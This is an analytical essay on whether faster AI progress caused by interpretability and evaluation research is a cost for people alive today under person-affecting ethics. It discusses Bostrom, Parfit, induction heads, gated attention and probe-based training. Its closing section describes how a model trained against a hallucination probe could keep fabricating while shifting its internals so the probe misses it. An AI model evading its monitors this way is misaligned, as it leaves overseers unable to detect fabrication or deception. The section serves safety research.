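# Whether faster AI progress caused by interpretability and evaluation research is a cost on person-affecting views

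## The question and the ideas it rests on

Research meant to make artificial intelligence safer can also make it more capable, and so bring advanced AI sooner. Advanced AI means, roughly, systems that could do most of the intellectual work people now do, including medical research. Many people who work on AI safety consider its earlier arrival a drawback because it leaves less time to prevent a disaster. Whether it is one depends on facts about AI and medicine, and on the ethical question of how much weight to give people alive today compared with people who may or may not come to exist.

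A case from 2022 shows the side effect on a small scale. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with the words before it. Researchers studying how these models work internally had traced much of their skill at picking up patterns to a simple operation that finds the last place the current symbol appeared and copies what came next. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used that operation to test rival designs that need less computation on long texts. In the test, a model reads about thirty symbols, one of them a special marker. The marker appears again at the end, and the model has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. A small attention model scored 100%, while two of the rival designs scored 36% and 7%. Fu and colleagues then designed a component to do what the test required, and it also scored 100%.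 A model that combined this component with two layers of attention predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a Transformer of the same size, and hybrids of this kind generated text 2.4 times faster than Transformers.

Those results have no bearing on when advanced AI will arrive. But suppose interpretability researchers later publish an account of how some part of a model works, engineers elsewhere use it to build a better model, and advanced AI arrives a week sooner as a result. Who gains from the earlier arrival, and who loses?

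### The terms

Interpretability is the study of an AI model's internal computations to explain how the model works. It is needed because nobody writes a model's abilities line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and the engineers may not know why it works. Researchers found the copying operation in the 2022 case through this kind of study. The hope for safety is that similar work will one day show whether a model that gives reassuring answers has less reassuring internal computations.

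A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as aid a cyberattack or automate AI research. For instance, an evaluator might put a model in a simulated company network and see whether it can break into the protected machines. Automating AI research is included because a model that can build its own successor could make AI progress too fast for people to check. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, tests for abilities of this sort. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at such work, and that the improvement is becoming harder to measure.

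Spillover is the part of a safety project's effect that makes AI more capable or brings advanced AI sooner. The speed-up is how much sooner advanced AI arrives because of the project, compared with what would have happened without it. If other engineers would have found the same improvement a month later by trial and error, the project brought that improvement forward by only a month, and may have brought advanced AI forward by much less. The safety gain is how much the project directly lowers the risk of catastrophe, leaving aside its effect on timing. In the opening case, the better model is spillover and the week is the speed-up. The safety gain is however much the published account lowers the risk by helping people find and fix dangerous behaviour.

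Evaluations can have spillover too, because other developers can learn what works from a good measurement. In 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It said the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. A company also has commercial reasons to keep such details from its rivals, so the redactions are weak evidence of how large the spillover would have been. They do show that Anthropic, which had access to all the material, thought or at least said that there might be some.

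A launch is the moment when a developer deploys advanced AI, which then either succeeds or causes a catastrophe. Deployment would more likely come in steps, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that reasoning about a single moment should carry over to messier cases. Catastrophe risk is the chance that launch kills everyone alive, or the expected share of people it kills. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a 1% risk means 82 million expected deaths, whether it is a 1% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 1% of people die. Someone who cares only about how many present people die can treat these two cases as equal, but someone who also cares about later generations can't, because those generations would never exist if everyone died.

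On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people, so creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain. If a couple could have a happy child and decide not to, their choice on this view makes nothing worse, because there is no child for whom it is worse. Curing a child who already exists is a gain, because that child is better off. Versions of the view differ in how they treat people whose existence depends on what we do now. Bostrom uses a simple version that counts only the interests of people who already exist.

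Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including people not yet born, matter most in many of today's important choices. For example, a longtermist donor might fund work that slightly lowers the risk of human extinction instead of fighting a disease that is killing thousands this year, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

Extinction is terrible on both views. On a person-affecting view, this is because it kills everyone now alive, and we can weigh that loss against other deaths among the same people.

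### Two opposed first answers

Getting advanced AI a week sooner can look like an obvious benefit. Bostrom uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page since updated, put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. Either figure gives about 1.2 million deaths a week. If advanced AI leads to treatments for most of what kills people, and the treatments come a week sooner because the AI did, then close to that many people survive who would otherwise have died.

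The people who benefit are those who would have died in the last week before the treatments reached them. That week may come years after launch, because treatments take time to develop, test and distribute. So the benefit to the living depends on treatments also arriving sooner when AI does. If clinical trials or hospital budgets set the date of a cure, advancing AI by a week may advance the cure by less than a week.

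Launching a week earlier can also look clearly harmful, because safety researchers have seven fewer days to work before launch. If the risk of catastrophe was falling as they worked, the earlier launch is slightly riskier, both for people alive now and for their possible descendants. Someone could therefore object to it without caring about future generations.

A small increase in catastrophe risk can outweigh the benefit to living people of a week's speed-up. About 1.2 million people die in a week, or about 0.015% of the 8.2 billion alive. Counting only lives, an increase in risk of 0.015 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 7,000, would therefore cancel everything the living could gain from that week. But a week is a short time, and a typical week of safety research quite possibly lowers the risk by less than this. No one can measure the reduction directly, and much of the disagreement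 about speed-ups among people who care about the living comes from different guesses at it. The count is also crude because it treats all deaths alike, whether a person loses two years of life or sixty.

Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient could wait for a more skilled surgeon, but the disease may kill them first. He contrasts this with the more familiar comparison to Russian roulette, where a person who declines to play is perfectly safe. Without some large change in medicine, nearly everyone now alive will die within a century. On his view, this makes some risk from AI worth running, and he builds a model of how long to wait. Some delay can still be worthwhile, since even a patient who is right to have the operation would be making a mistake to rush into it a week before the better surgeon arrives.

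### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that interpretability research "speeds up AI" might be answering any of three questions: whether the speedup it causes is good or bad on its own, whether the research project as a whole is good or bad, and whether AI progress in general should be faster. The answers can differ, as some invented figures show.

Say a project brings launch forward by a week, and the lost week of safety work raises catastrophe risk by 0.02 percentage points. That is about 1.6 million expected deaths, against at most 1.2 million lives saved by earlier medicine. The spillover is a net cost, even if only the living count. Now add that the project's findings lower catastrophe risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth about 8 million lives. The project as a whole is clearly good, and a researcher who dropped it because of the spillover would have done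 the living a disservice. (The researcher might still look for a way to get the findings to people who work on safety without handing the same help to everyone else.)

If the lost week added only 0.01 percentage points of risk, half the first figure, the spillover would benefit people alive today, provided that medical progress keeps pace. Even a project that did nothing for safety would then be a net benefit to them. That would be an odd defence of safety research, though, because the project would have failed at its purpose and helped medicine by accident. A longtermist could accept every number in the example and still call the spillover a cost, because they would also count the risk to future generations.

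Whether AI in general should go faster is a much bigger question, because it concerns months or years and involves governments, competition between companies, and how others respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want nations to ban the development of advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. But for many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it. A person could agree with either side and still not know whether a speedup of one week is good or bad.

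AI developers are now discussing limits on pace. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that companies adopt common limits, based in part on how well their models compress text after the first stage of training. A company would cross each limit only when its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, but pointed out drawbacks in using the compression measure as a limit. Under a scheme like this, better interpretability would by design bring the next generation of models sooner, because it would help companies reach the milestone. Companies would be choosing to allow faster progress in return for better understanding, whereas nobody chose that trade in the opening case.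 Whether the trade is a good one is part of the general argument about pace.

### The setting in late 2026

Leading developers expect advanced AI soon, and AI already does much of the work of building it. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought one was a few years away. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, against a few percent at the start of 2025. By August it led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% earlier in the year, though no part of the work ran without people, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. Some 30,000 AI agents worked on Anthropic's main research platform at any one time, so an AI may be what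 turns the next interpretability paper into a better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration. He also cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. At the faster pace, an improvement that would once have saved a month saves only about two weeks, but each of those weeks is a larger share of the time left for safety work.

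To judge whether a particular speed-up is a cost, one has to:

1. decide whose lives count;
2. trace how interpretability and evaluations make AI more capable;
3. calculate when a speed-up helps people now alive;
4. compare the longtermist sum;
5. test the result against differences in age, the lack of consent, and doubts about how soon medicine would improve;
6. apply it to a real project, with its own speed-up, safety gain and choices about publication.

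## Deciding whose lives count

Suppose advanced AI would launch in the last week of 2031, but spillover from a safety project brings the launch forward by a week. Rosa is seventy today and has a weak heart. Tom will be born in 2029. Mina's parents will conceive her in 2035, provided that the earlier launch happens and goes well. Everyone who holds a person-affecting view agrees that Rosa counts. They disagree about Tom and Mina, and whether the earlier launch is good or bad can depend on which of them count.

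In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley sorts these views by which people they treat as "extra", meaning people whose happiness does not matter in the same way as everyone else's. For presentists, the extra people are those who do not exist yet; for necessitarians, those whose existence depends on the choice at hand; and for actualists, those who never exist.

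| | Rosa | Tom | Mina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | counts | does not count until he exists | does not count |
| Necessitarianism | counts | counts if he would exist either way | does not count |
| Actualism | counts | counts if he does come to exist | counts if she does come to exist |

### Children born before launch

Suppose a catastrophe in 2031 would kill Tom at the age of two. A presentist deciding in 2026 gives his death no weight because Tom does not exist yet, but would have to give it full weight if the same decision came up in 2030, which is hard to defend. In "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. Whoever left the glass has harmed the child, even though the child did not exist at the time.

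Leaving out children like Tom makes only a small difference to the calculation. Roughly 130 million children are born each year, so about 650 million will be born before a launch five years away. They add about 8% to the number of people a catastrophe could kill. Few of them would be among the 1.2 million people who die in a given week, so they add little to the benefit of earlier medicine. Counting them therefore lowers the increase in catastrophe risk that cancels a week's benefit from about 0.015 percentage points to about 0.014. The difference is somewhat larger if we count years of life instead of lives. A toddler can expect about seventy more years, while Bostrom puts the average for people alive today at about forty, so the children add about 14% to the years of life a catastrophe would take.

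The choice between presentism and its rivals matters more the longer advanced AI takes to arrive. If it arrived in forty years, about half the people alive then would be people who do not exist today, so a presentist would ignore half the possible victims.

### Why an earlier launch means different people

To apply necessitarianism, one has to know who would exist whatever happens. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. Parfit argues that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. Even a few seconds' difference would almost certainly have meant a different sperm. So anything that changes when couples conceive changes which children they have. Parfit asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

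A launch a week earlier would alter when people heard the news, changed jobs, travelled and recovered from illness. More and more of the children conceived afterwards would be different people from those who would otherwise have been born. Parfit thinks that a century or two after a community chose between two economic policies, it would contain nobody who would have existed whichever policy it chose. After something as disruptive as the arrival of advanced AI, this might take much less time. Mina exists only if the launch comes early. Without the speed-up, her parents have a different child or perhaps never meet, so a necessitarian doesn't count her life.

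It is less clear whether a necessitarian should count Tom. The research starts to change people's lives when it is published, years before launch, because a better model then comes out in a different month and engineers stay late on different evenings. These changes may or may not affect Tom's parents before they conceive him. On a strict reading, few children born more than a year or two from now are sure to exist either way, so the group a necessitarian counts shrinks towards the group a presentist counts.

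There are two ways to avoid this. One, which Parfit suggests, is to ignore how an act changes who exists when we cannot predict the change, and treat the choice as if it affected the same people. The other is to adopt what Thornley calls a wide view, which pairs people across the two outcomes even when they are different people. A narrow view compares each person only with himself or herself. If one child dies at two in a catastrophe and the child paired with him would have lived to eighty, the wide view counts the difference as a loss. Children like Tom count either way, and this seems the most sensible reading for someone who wants to know whether a speed-up is good for people.

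The narrow view has a stranger result for people born long after launch, who would never have existed without the speed-up. If the earlier launch is also more careless, people in 2150 could have lives that are worth living but much worse than the lives other people would have had in their place. On the narrow view, the speed-up did not make anyone born in 2150 worse off, and none of them gained from medicine improving a week sooner. One outcome seems worse than another even though it is worse for nobody, which Parfit calls the non-identity problem. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* gives an example outside AI, a carbon policy that makes each of the 8 billion people alive now slightly worse off and gives trillions of people much better lives two centuries from now. Without the policy, different people would have lived instead of those trillions.

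Actualists do count later generations, but their view gives a researcher little help in deciding what to do. If the project goes ahead and the launch succeeds, Mina exists and her good life counts in favour of going ahead. If the researchers drop the project, Mina never exists, another child does, and that child's good life counts in favour of dropping it. Thornley notes that, on strong actualism, we may be required to create a person if we do create them, and required not to if we don't. A strong actualist would therefore approve of the speed-up if it happened, and approve equally of its absence if it didn't.

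### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom has defined the person-affecting view in two ways. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he described a version of utilitarianism in which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now "and to those persons that will come to exist". In 2026, he counted only the interests of existing people, and contrasted this with an impersonal perspective that also counts future generations who may or may not exist depending on what we do. Tom easily fits the 2003 definition. He fits neither side of the 2026 contrast well, because he does not exist yet but may well come to exist whatever we do.

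Bostrom's 2003 essay is mostly about how much good is lost when humanity delays settling space, but one passage asks whether someone with a person-affecting view should favour speed or safety. His answer depends on whether anyone now alive could live long enough to enjoy what advanced technology might bring. If the chance of that is negligible, extinction would take about forty years of life from each person now alive. Bostrom thinks this loss is comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not take priority over everything else.

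But he also thought that putting the chance below about 1% was unwarranted, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. The benefit might be extremely long lives with much greater mental powers, in which case even a 1% chance could be worth a great deal to the people concerned. They would lose that chance if humanity went extinct, or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance the two dangers, whereas a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

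Although Bostrom's 2003 definition included people who would come to exist, his figures covered only the six billion then alive. The narrower 2026 definition matches those figures. If launch is about five years away, counting children born before then changes the balance by less than a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much a week of research improves safety. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects instead that many living people, himself included, care about future generations, and that Bostrom's calculations leave out this concern.

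### Miserable lives

So far we have assumed that the people who might come to exist after launch would have lives worth living. Many people with person-affecting views think it matters a great deal if they would not. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, which says that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone if we can foresee that their life would be too bad to be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be good. Most of us think this way about parents. A couple who know that any child of theirs would live in agony have a reason not to conceive, but a couple who decide against having a happy child have done nothing wrong.

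Thornley gives an example that supports treating good and bad lives differently. Nikita makes people who count slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. She seems to have acted rightly, but if extra people's lives did not matter, whether good or bad, she would have acted wrongly.

The asymmetry can turn a speed-up from a net benefit into a net harm. The one-week speed-up that adds 0.01 percentage points to catastrophe risk causes about 0.8 million expected deaths and saves 1.2 million lives, a net gain of 0.4 million. But a launch could also go wrong without killing everyone, for example by letting a cruel regime use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Suppose that losing a week of safety work adds a one-in-a-million chance of a regime that lasts ten thousand years, under which a trillion people have lives not worth living. In expectation, that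 adds a million such lives. If creating one of them is as bad as letting one living person die early, they outweigh the net gain of 0.4 million, and the speed-up does more harm than good. These people would not have existed otherwise, but their lives still count, because on the asymmetry we have reason not to create lives like theirs.

All these figures are invented, and nobody knows whether a lost week would raise the chance of such a regime. An earlier launch might lower it, if more careful developers were ahead then. Still, an increase far too small to detect could change the answer, so someone who accepts the asymmetry can't settle the question by counting deaths among the living.

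They also have to decide whether happy future lives can make up for miserable ones. On what Thornley calls very hard views, they never can. On hard views, enough happy lives can, but they still cannot justify harming someone who counts anyway. Extinction would prevent every miserable life that might otherwise follow, so someone who holds a very hard view has to count this as a point in favour of a riskier AI launch. That is a good reason to be suspicious of very hard views. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer rejects the asymmetry altogether. He thinks no defence of it succeeds, and that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

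### Whether delaying a cure harms the patient

Some philosophers think we should minimise harm rather than add up benefits. On the harm-minimising views that Thornley groups together, a person is harmed to the extent that their life goes worse than it could have gone, and nobody is harmed in an outcome where they do not exist. If Rosa dies three days before a treatment reaches her, and faster AI progress would have brought it in time, she has lost the years she could have had. That loss counts in the same way as if a catastrophe had killed her. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and these views do not account for that difference.

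The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that regulations to slow AI would harm the sick. He thinks that if he had cancer and someone stopped a cure from being ready in time, that person would have harmed him. A critic replied that people sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding a cure. Barnett answered with the case of a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. He thinks a government that forces companies to slow down is like the gunman, while someone who chooses not to advance medicine is not.

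The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but did not think force was the reason. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without forcing anyone. And someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people a later discovery might have saved, since they had no right to the work. The critic's better point seems to be that a patient on the operating table has a claim on the surgeon that the rest of us do not have on research nobody has done yet. This does not show that the deaths are unimportant, and Barnett can fairly say that he cares about whether people die.

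Barnett objects to governments that hold others back, and this objection applies less strongly to a safety researcher. A researcher who keeps a finding private, or chooses a project with less spillover, prevents nobody else from making progress, so by Barnett's own test they are declining to contribute. A researcher who publishes may add to a risk that falls on everyone. That is somewhat closer to what the factory does, although other people have to build and launch the dangerous system before anyone dies.

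Anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one should therefore be less in favor of the speed-up. In the example with 0.8 million expected deaths and 1.2 million lives saved, the net benefit disappears once a death from the launch counts 1.5 times as much as a death from disease.

### Discounting and favouring one's own country

A person-affecting view is different from a lack of concern about the distant future. Economists often discount later effects by some percentage a year. Parfit points out that at 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thinks this is indefensible because distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space.

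A necessitarian need not discount the future. If the broken glass in the wood cuts a child 500 years from now, and that child would have existed anyway, the injury counts in full. Someone who discounts at 5% a year would give that injury almost no weight, but would count a happy child conceived next year as a gain at nearly full value. The necessitarian would see no gain in creating that child. The two approaches can be combined, as in the versions of Bostrom's 2026 model that count only existing people and discount their later years.

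A government that counts only its own citizens leaves out billions of living foreigners, whom every person-affecting view includes, and it may care a good deal about citizens who are not yet born. Even so, this partiality need not change whether a speed-up counts as a cost. A country with 1% of the world's people and an average death rate has 1% of the lives to save in a week and 1% of the lives to lose in a catastrophe. As long as new treatments reach it as soon as they reach everyone else, the expected benefit and the expected loss shrink by the same proportion.

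### The main objection

Narveson (1967) set out the reasoning behind person-affecting views in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. He argued that we should decide how to act by considering how people would be affected, and that unborn people are not a special kind of people, so nobody misses out by never being born.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) tested this reasoning with a case that resembles what some people hope for from advanced AI. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of us dies. On a narrow person-affecting view, nothing bad has happened, because this outcome is worse for no one. Parfit thought this deeply mistaken, given how much our successors might achieve. Such views do count the deaths in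 an AI catastrophe, but according to this objection they leave out most of what would be lost.

Another of Parfit's cases involves only one child. If Clare conceives now, her child will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, even though conceiving now would be worse for nobody. A defender of person-affecting views can handle this case by adopting a wide view, which compares the child Clare has with the child she could have had. Parfit came to think that the best solution was some kind of wider person-affecting principle. But pairing people does not help with the thousand-year lives, because there are no later people to pair with the ones who never exist.

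The best reply is that the alternative would require too much sacrifice from the living. Thornley, who rejects person-affecting views, illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose all eight billion of us could slightly raise the chance of a future containing a hundred quadrillion wonderful lives by making our own wonderful lives barely worth living. On a view that adds up expected happiness regardless of whose it is, we would have to do so even if the chance rose by less than one in a million. Person-affecting views avoid this conclusion, which for many people is their main appeal.

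Thornley thinks the attraction is mostly an illusion. He imagines a surgeon dividing Anna's brain and putting each half into a replica of her body, so that two people wake up, each with her psychology and a wonderful life ahead. If we treat both as extra, strict person-affecting views forbid the operation, even though it seems good for Anna. If we don't, their happiness counts like anyone else's. Now suppose that humans reproduced by dividing like this. The people of the far future would all count, and the living would have to make the same enormous sacrifice for a tiny chance of benefiting them. A defender can say that this sacrifice is more reasonable because those later people would be continuations of ourselves rather than strangers who might never exist. Thornley does not think that makes much difference, but he admits that he has no further argument on this point.

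## Tracing how interpretability research speeds up AI

An interpretability finding brings advanced AI closer only when somebody uses it to build, repair, train or sell a model. An engineer might use an explanation of how one model works to design a better model. A developer might diagnose and fix a fault in training, or use signals from inside a model as feedback for training it further. A better-understood model might also be reliable enough to sell to a hospital or a bank, which would attract investment in the next model.

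The evidence for these routes varies in strength. In a few cases, an experiment shows that an interpretability tool changed a model. In others, the designers credit an interpretability finding but might have managed without it. The rest is conjecture. Even proof that a tool changed one model doesn't prove a speed-up, since advanced AI arrives sooner only if the improvement lasts and nobody else would soon have found it.

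### Induction heads and the designs that followed

An attention layer contains many heads, which work in parallel and select which earlier words to draw on. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied a kind called induction heads, which perform the copying operation from the opening case. If a story mentions Amina Okafor once, and "Amina" comes up again a page later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, for each word, which word came before it. The induction head can then find "Okafor" by looking for a word that came after "Amina".

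Olsson and colleagues argued that this copying mechanism accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, which gave the designers of rival architectures a specific ability to try to match. Fu and colleagues took their copying test from this work. The designs that failed it were state space models, which save computation by reading a text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event, or compare words that are far apart.

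Their component, called H3, supplies both abilities with two memory units. Suppose a text contains the pairs "a 3" and "b 5", and the model must later give the partner of "a". The first unit stores only the last few symbols. If the symbol just before the "3" was "a", a multiplication passes the "3" to the second unit, which holds it for the rest of the text. Another multiplication releases the "3" when "a" appears again.

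H3 also did well on ordinary web text. The usual measure is perplexity, and a lower score means the model predicts the next word better. Among models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a Transformer scored 20.6, H3 scored 21.0, and the better of the two older state space models scored 24.0. A component aimed at a thirty-symbol test had therefore closed most of the gap between state space models and Transformers.

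Fu and colleagues acknowledge that induction heads inspired H3, but other results from the same experiments make it harder to give induction heads the credit for its performance. The hybrid that beat the Transformer scored 19.6, but the older design that had done worst on the copying test reached 19.8 when given two attention layers. Most of the advantage over the Transformer therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer. The faster text generation came from the running summary, which the older designs also had. The second test, recalling the partner of a symbol, goes back to a 2016 paper, published years before anyone described induction heads. The older designs scored 86% and 78% on it, against 100% for attention, so someone could have spotted the weakness without any interpretability research.

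*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) made the tests harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, and used them to develop a design without attention. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation in training. Its central operation ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read), and a hundred times as fast at 64,000. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes the paper's acknowledgements, where the Hyena team writes that the work "would not have been possible" without, among other things, research on the inner workings of Transformers. The borrowed tests did guide the design, so this credit reflects more than the usual generosity of acknowledgements. Like H3, Hyena is a case of acknowledged inspiration, though a somewhat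 stronger one.

No public evidence places H3 or Hyena in a leading language model by late 2026. This is only weak evidence that they aren't used, because leading developers mostly keep their designs secret. An indirect influence is more plausible. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a review of state space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with attention, and traces later high-speed code to software that came with H3. That software is hardware engineering and does not draw on the work on induction heads. According to the review, these models were still limited because they processed every word by the same fixed rule. Later designs such as Mamba let the rule vary with the input. If a leading model today uses some descendant of H3, interpretability probably contributed only a small part of it.

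### Attention sinks and the gate

Researchers studying attention patterns noticed that many heads put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. They call this an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when none of the available tokens is useful.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found a small change that almost removes the sink. Several of them work at Alibaba, on the team behind the Qwen models. After a head has gathered its information, a gate multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, and can thereby turn down a head that has nothing to add. In a model with 15 billion parameters, these were the results:

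| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 6.03 | 5.76 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.9 | 55.3 |

These gains are large for such a small change. A slimmed-down gate with 1.6 million extra parameters lowered perplexity to 5.79, while adding 400 million parameters in a more ordinary way lowered it only to 5.96. The gate slowed the model by less than 2%. The gain was smaller in some other settings, including the longest training run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where perplexity fell from 6.18 to 6.13. It was much larger on very long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended their models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 59 on a test of long-text skills and the ungated one scored 32.

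Gates are an old device in neural networks, and Qiu and colleagues found the best one by comparing more than thirty variants. They investigated why it worked only afterwards, so the study of attention sinks did not lead them to it. Removing the sink also seems not to have been the main source of the improvement, since a gate in another position left about 30% of attention on the first token and still delivered over three quarters of the gain in perplexity. The sink may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues think that ungated models depend on it in a way that breaks down when a text is longer than those they were trained on, though they offer no rigorous theory of this.

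The claim that interpretability research produced the gate is conjecture. The research did help explain the gate afterwards, which has some value because engineers can see which of its features they have to keep when they change the rest of the model.

### Finding faults in training

Error sometimes jumps suddenly during large training runs, which can waste weeks of computation. When Qiu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training changes the model, some of their ungated models failed to train. The gated ones trained, and in several cases did better than before. The suspected cause of the failures is a few very large values inside the model, which lead to rounding errors. In the 15-billion-parameter model, these peaked at about 1,050 on average without the gate and 94 with it. If that diagnosis is right, engineers can check for such values when a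 training run goes wrong.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, made a more deliberate diagnosis. In September 2026 Ai2, the research institute that makes the open Olmo models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that preserved wider gains in ability. The examples came from a late stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Such data can teach a useful skill and an unwanted behaviour together. A developer who cannot tell which examples cause the behaviour may have to discard a whole dataset or retrain repeatedly. Goodfire's work influenced a real model, but how much time it would save a leading developer is conjecture.

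### Training on a model's own internals

Goodfire wants to go further and use interpretability while a model is still learning. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist Thomas McGrath complains that developers now train a model, test it, adjust something and train again, without seeing what each piece of data teaches. For example, ordinary training on many texts in which a model does sums while talking like a pirate teaches both arithmetic and pirate talk. McGrath would like to inspect the two lessons and keep only the arithmetic.

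He gives two main reasons for the programme. Developers could better control which values a model learns, and models could learn more from less data, because an expert's comments in plain language carry more information than a score. The second would make AI more capable, so the spillover here is one of the purposes of the research, and it comes from the same tool as the hoped-for safety gain.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reported an early test of the approach on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

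1. A stronger model with web search checked the factual claims in Gemma's long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.
2. The team used these verdicts to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate the chance that a claim is false.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to choose whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.
4. Other probes graded the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model towards whatever earned good grades.

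The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors, 35 from inserting corrections while it was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 from the errors that the corrections resolved. The same alarms and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 30% without extra training, so about half of the full reduction was possible without training on internal signals.

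The cost saving was more striking. Grading with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps of training, against an estimated $344,000 for grading with the stronger model and web search. Scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point fall in general knowledge. Gemma also made as many factual claims as before, so training had not simply made it more cautious. The same model labelled the training data and judged the results, which is a weakness, although Prasad and colleagues checked its work by hand.

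This is a proven effect on a model's reliability. It could affect capabilities too, because reinforcement learning has worked best in areas like mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. If developers can use a model's internals to grade other kinds of work as easily, they can train for much more of it. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model*, a product page, reports that internal feedback helped a model that designs materials produce about 30% more viable candidates. That would be a direct gain in ability, though the figure comes from the company selling the method.

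### When the signal stops being trustworthy

If training penalizes a model whenever a probe detects that it is making things up, the model can learn to stop. It can also keep making things up while its internal activity shifts into a pattern the probe misses. Its scores look equally good either way, but in the second case developers can no longer rely on the probe to detect fabrication. This training could then speed up AI progress while making AI less safe, which would be bad for both people alive now and future generations.

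Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the grading probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could therefore improve its grade only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own internals. In this experiment, writing fewer falsehoods was apparently easier than writing falsehoods that the probe missed. The grading probes also worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. They were imperfect, though, and the separate alarm caught just 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might still defeat the safeguard.

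McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, were franker about the limits in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. McGrath said that nobody should yet use these methods on a leading company's main training run, and Balsam would not currently use them to make a model less deceptive. These seem the right limits. The team could find out whether its probe had failed because a web search can show that a claim about history is false. There is no equally convenient check for deception, where a failed probe would also do the most damage.

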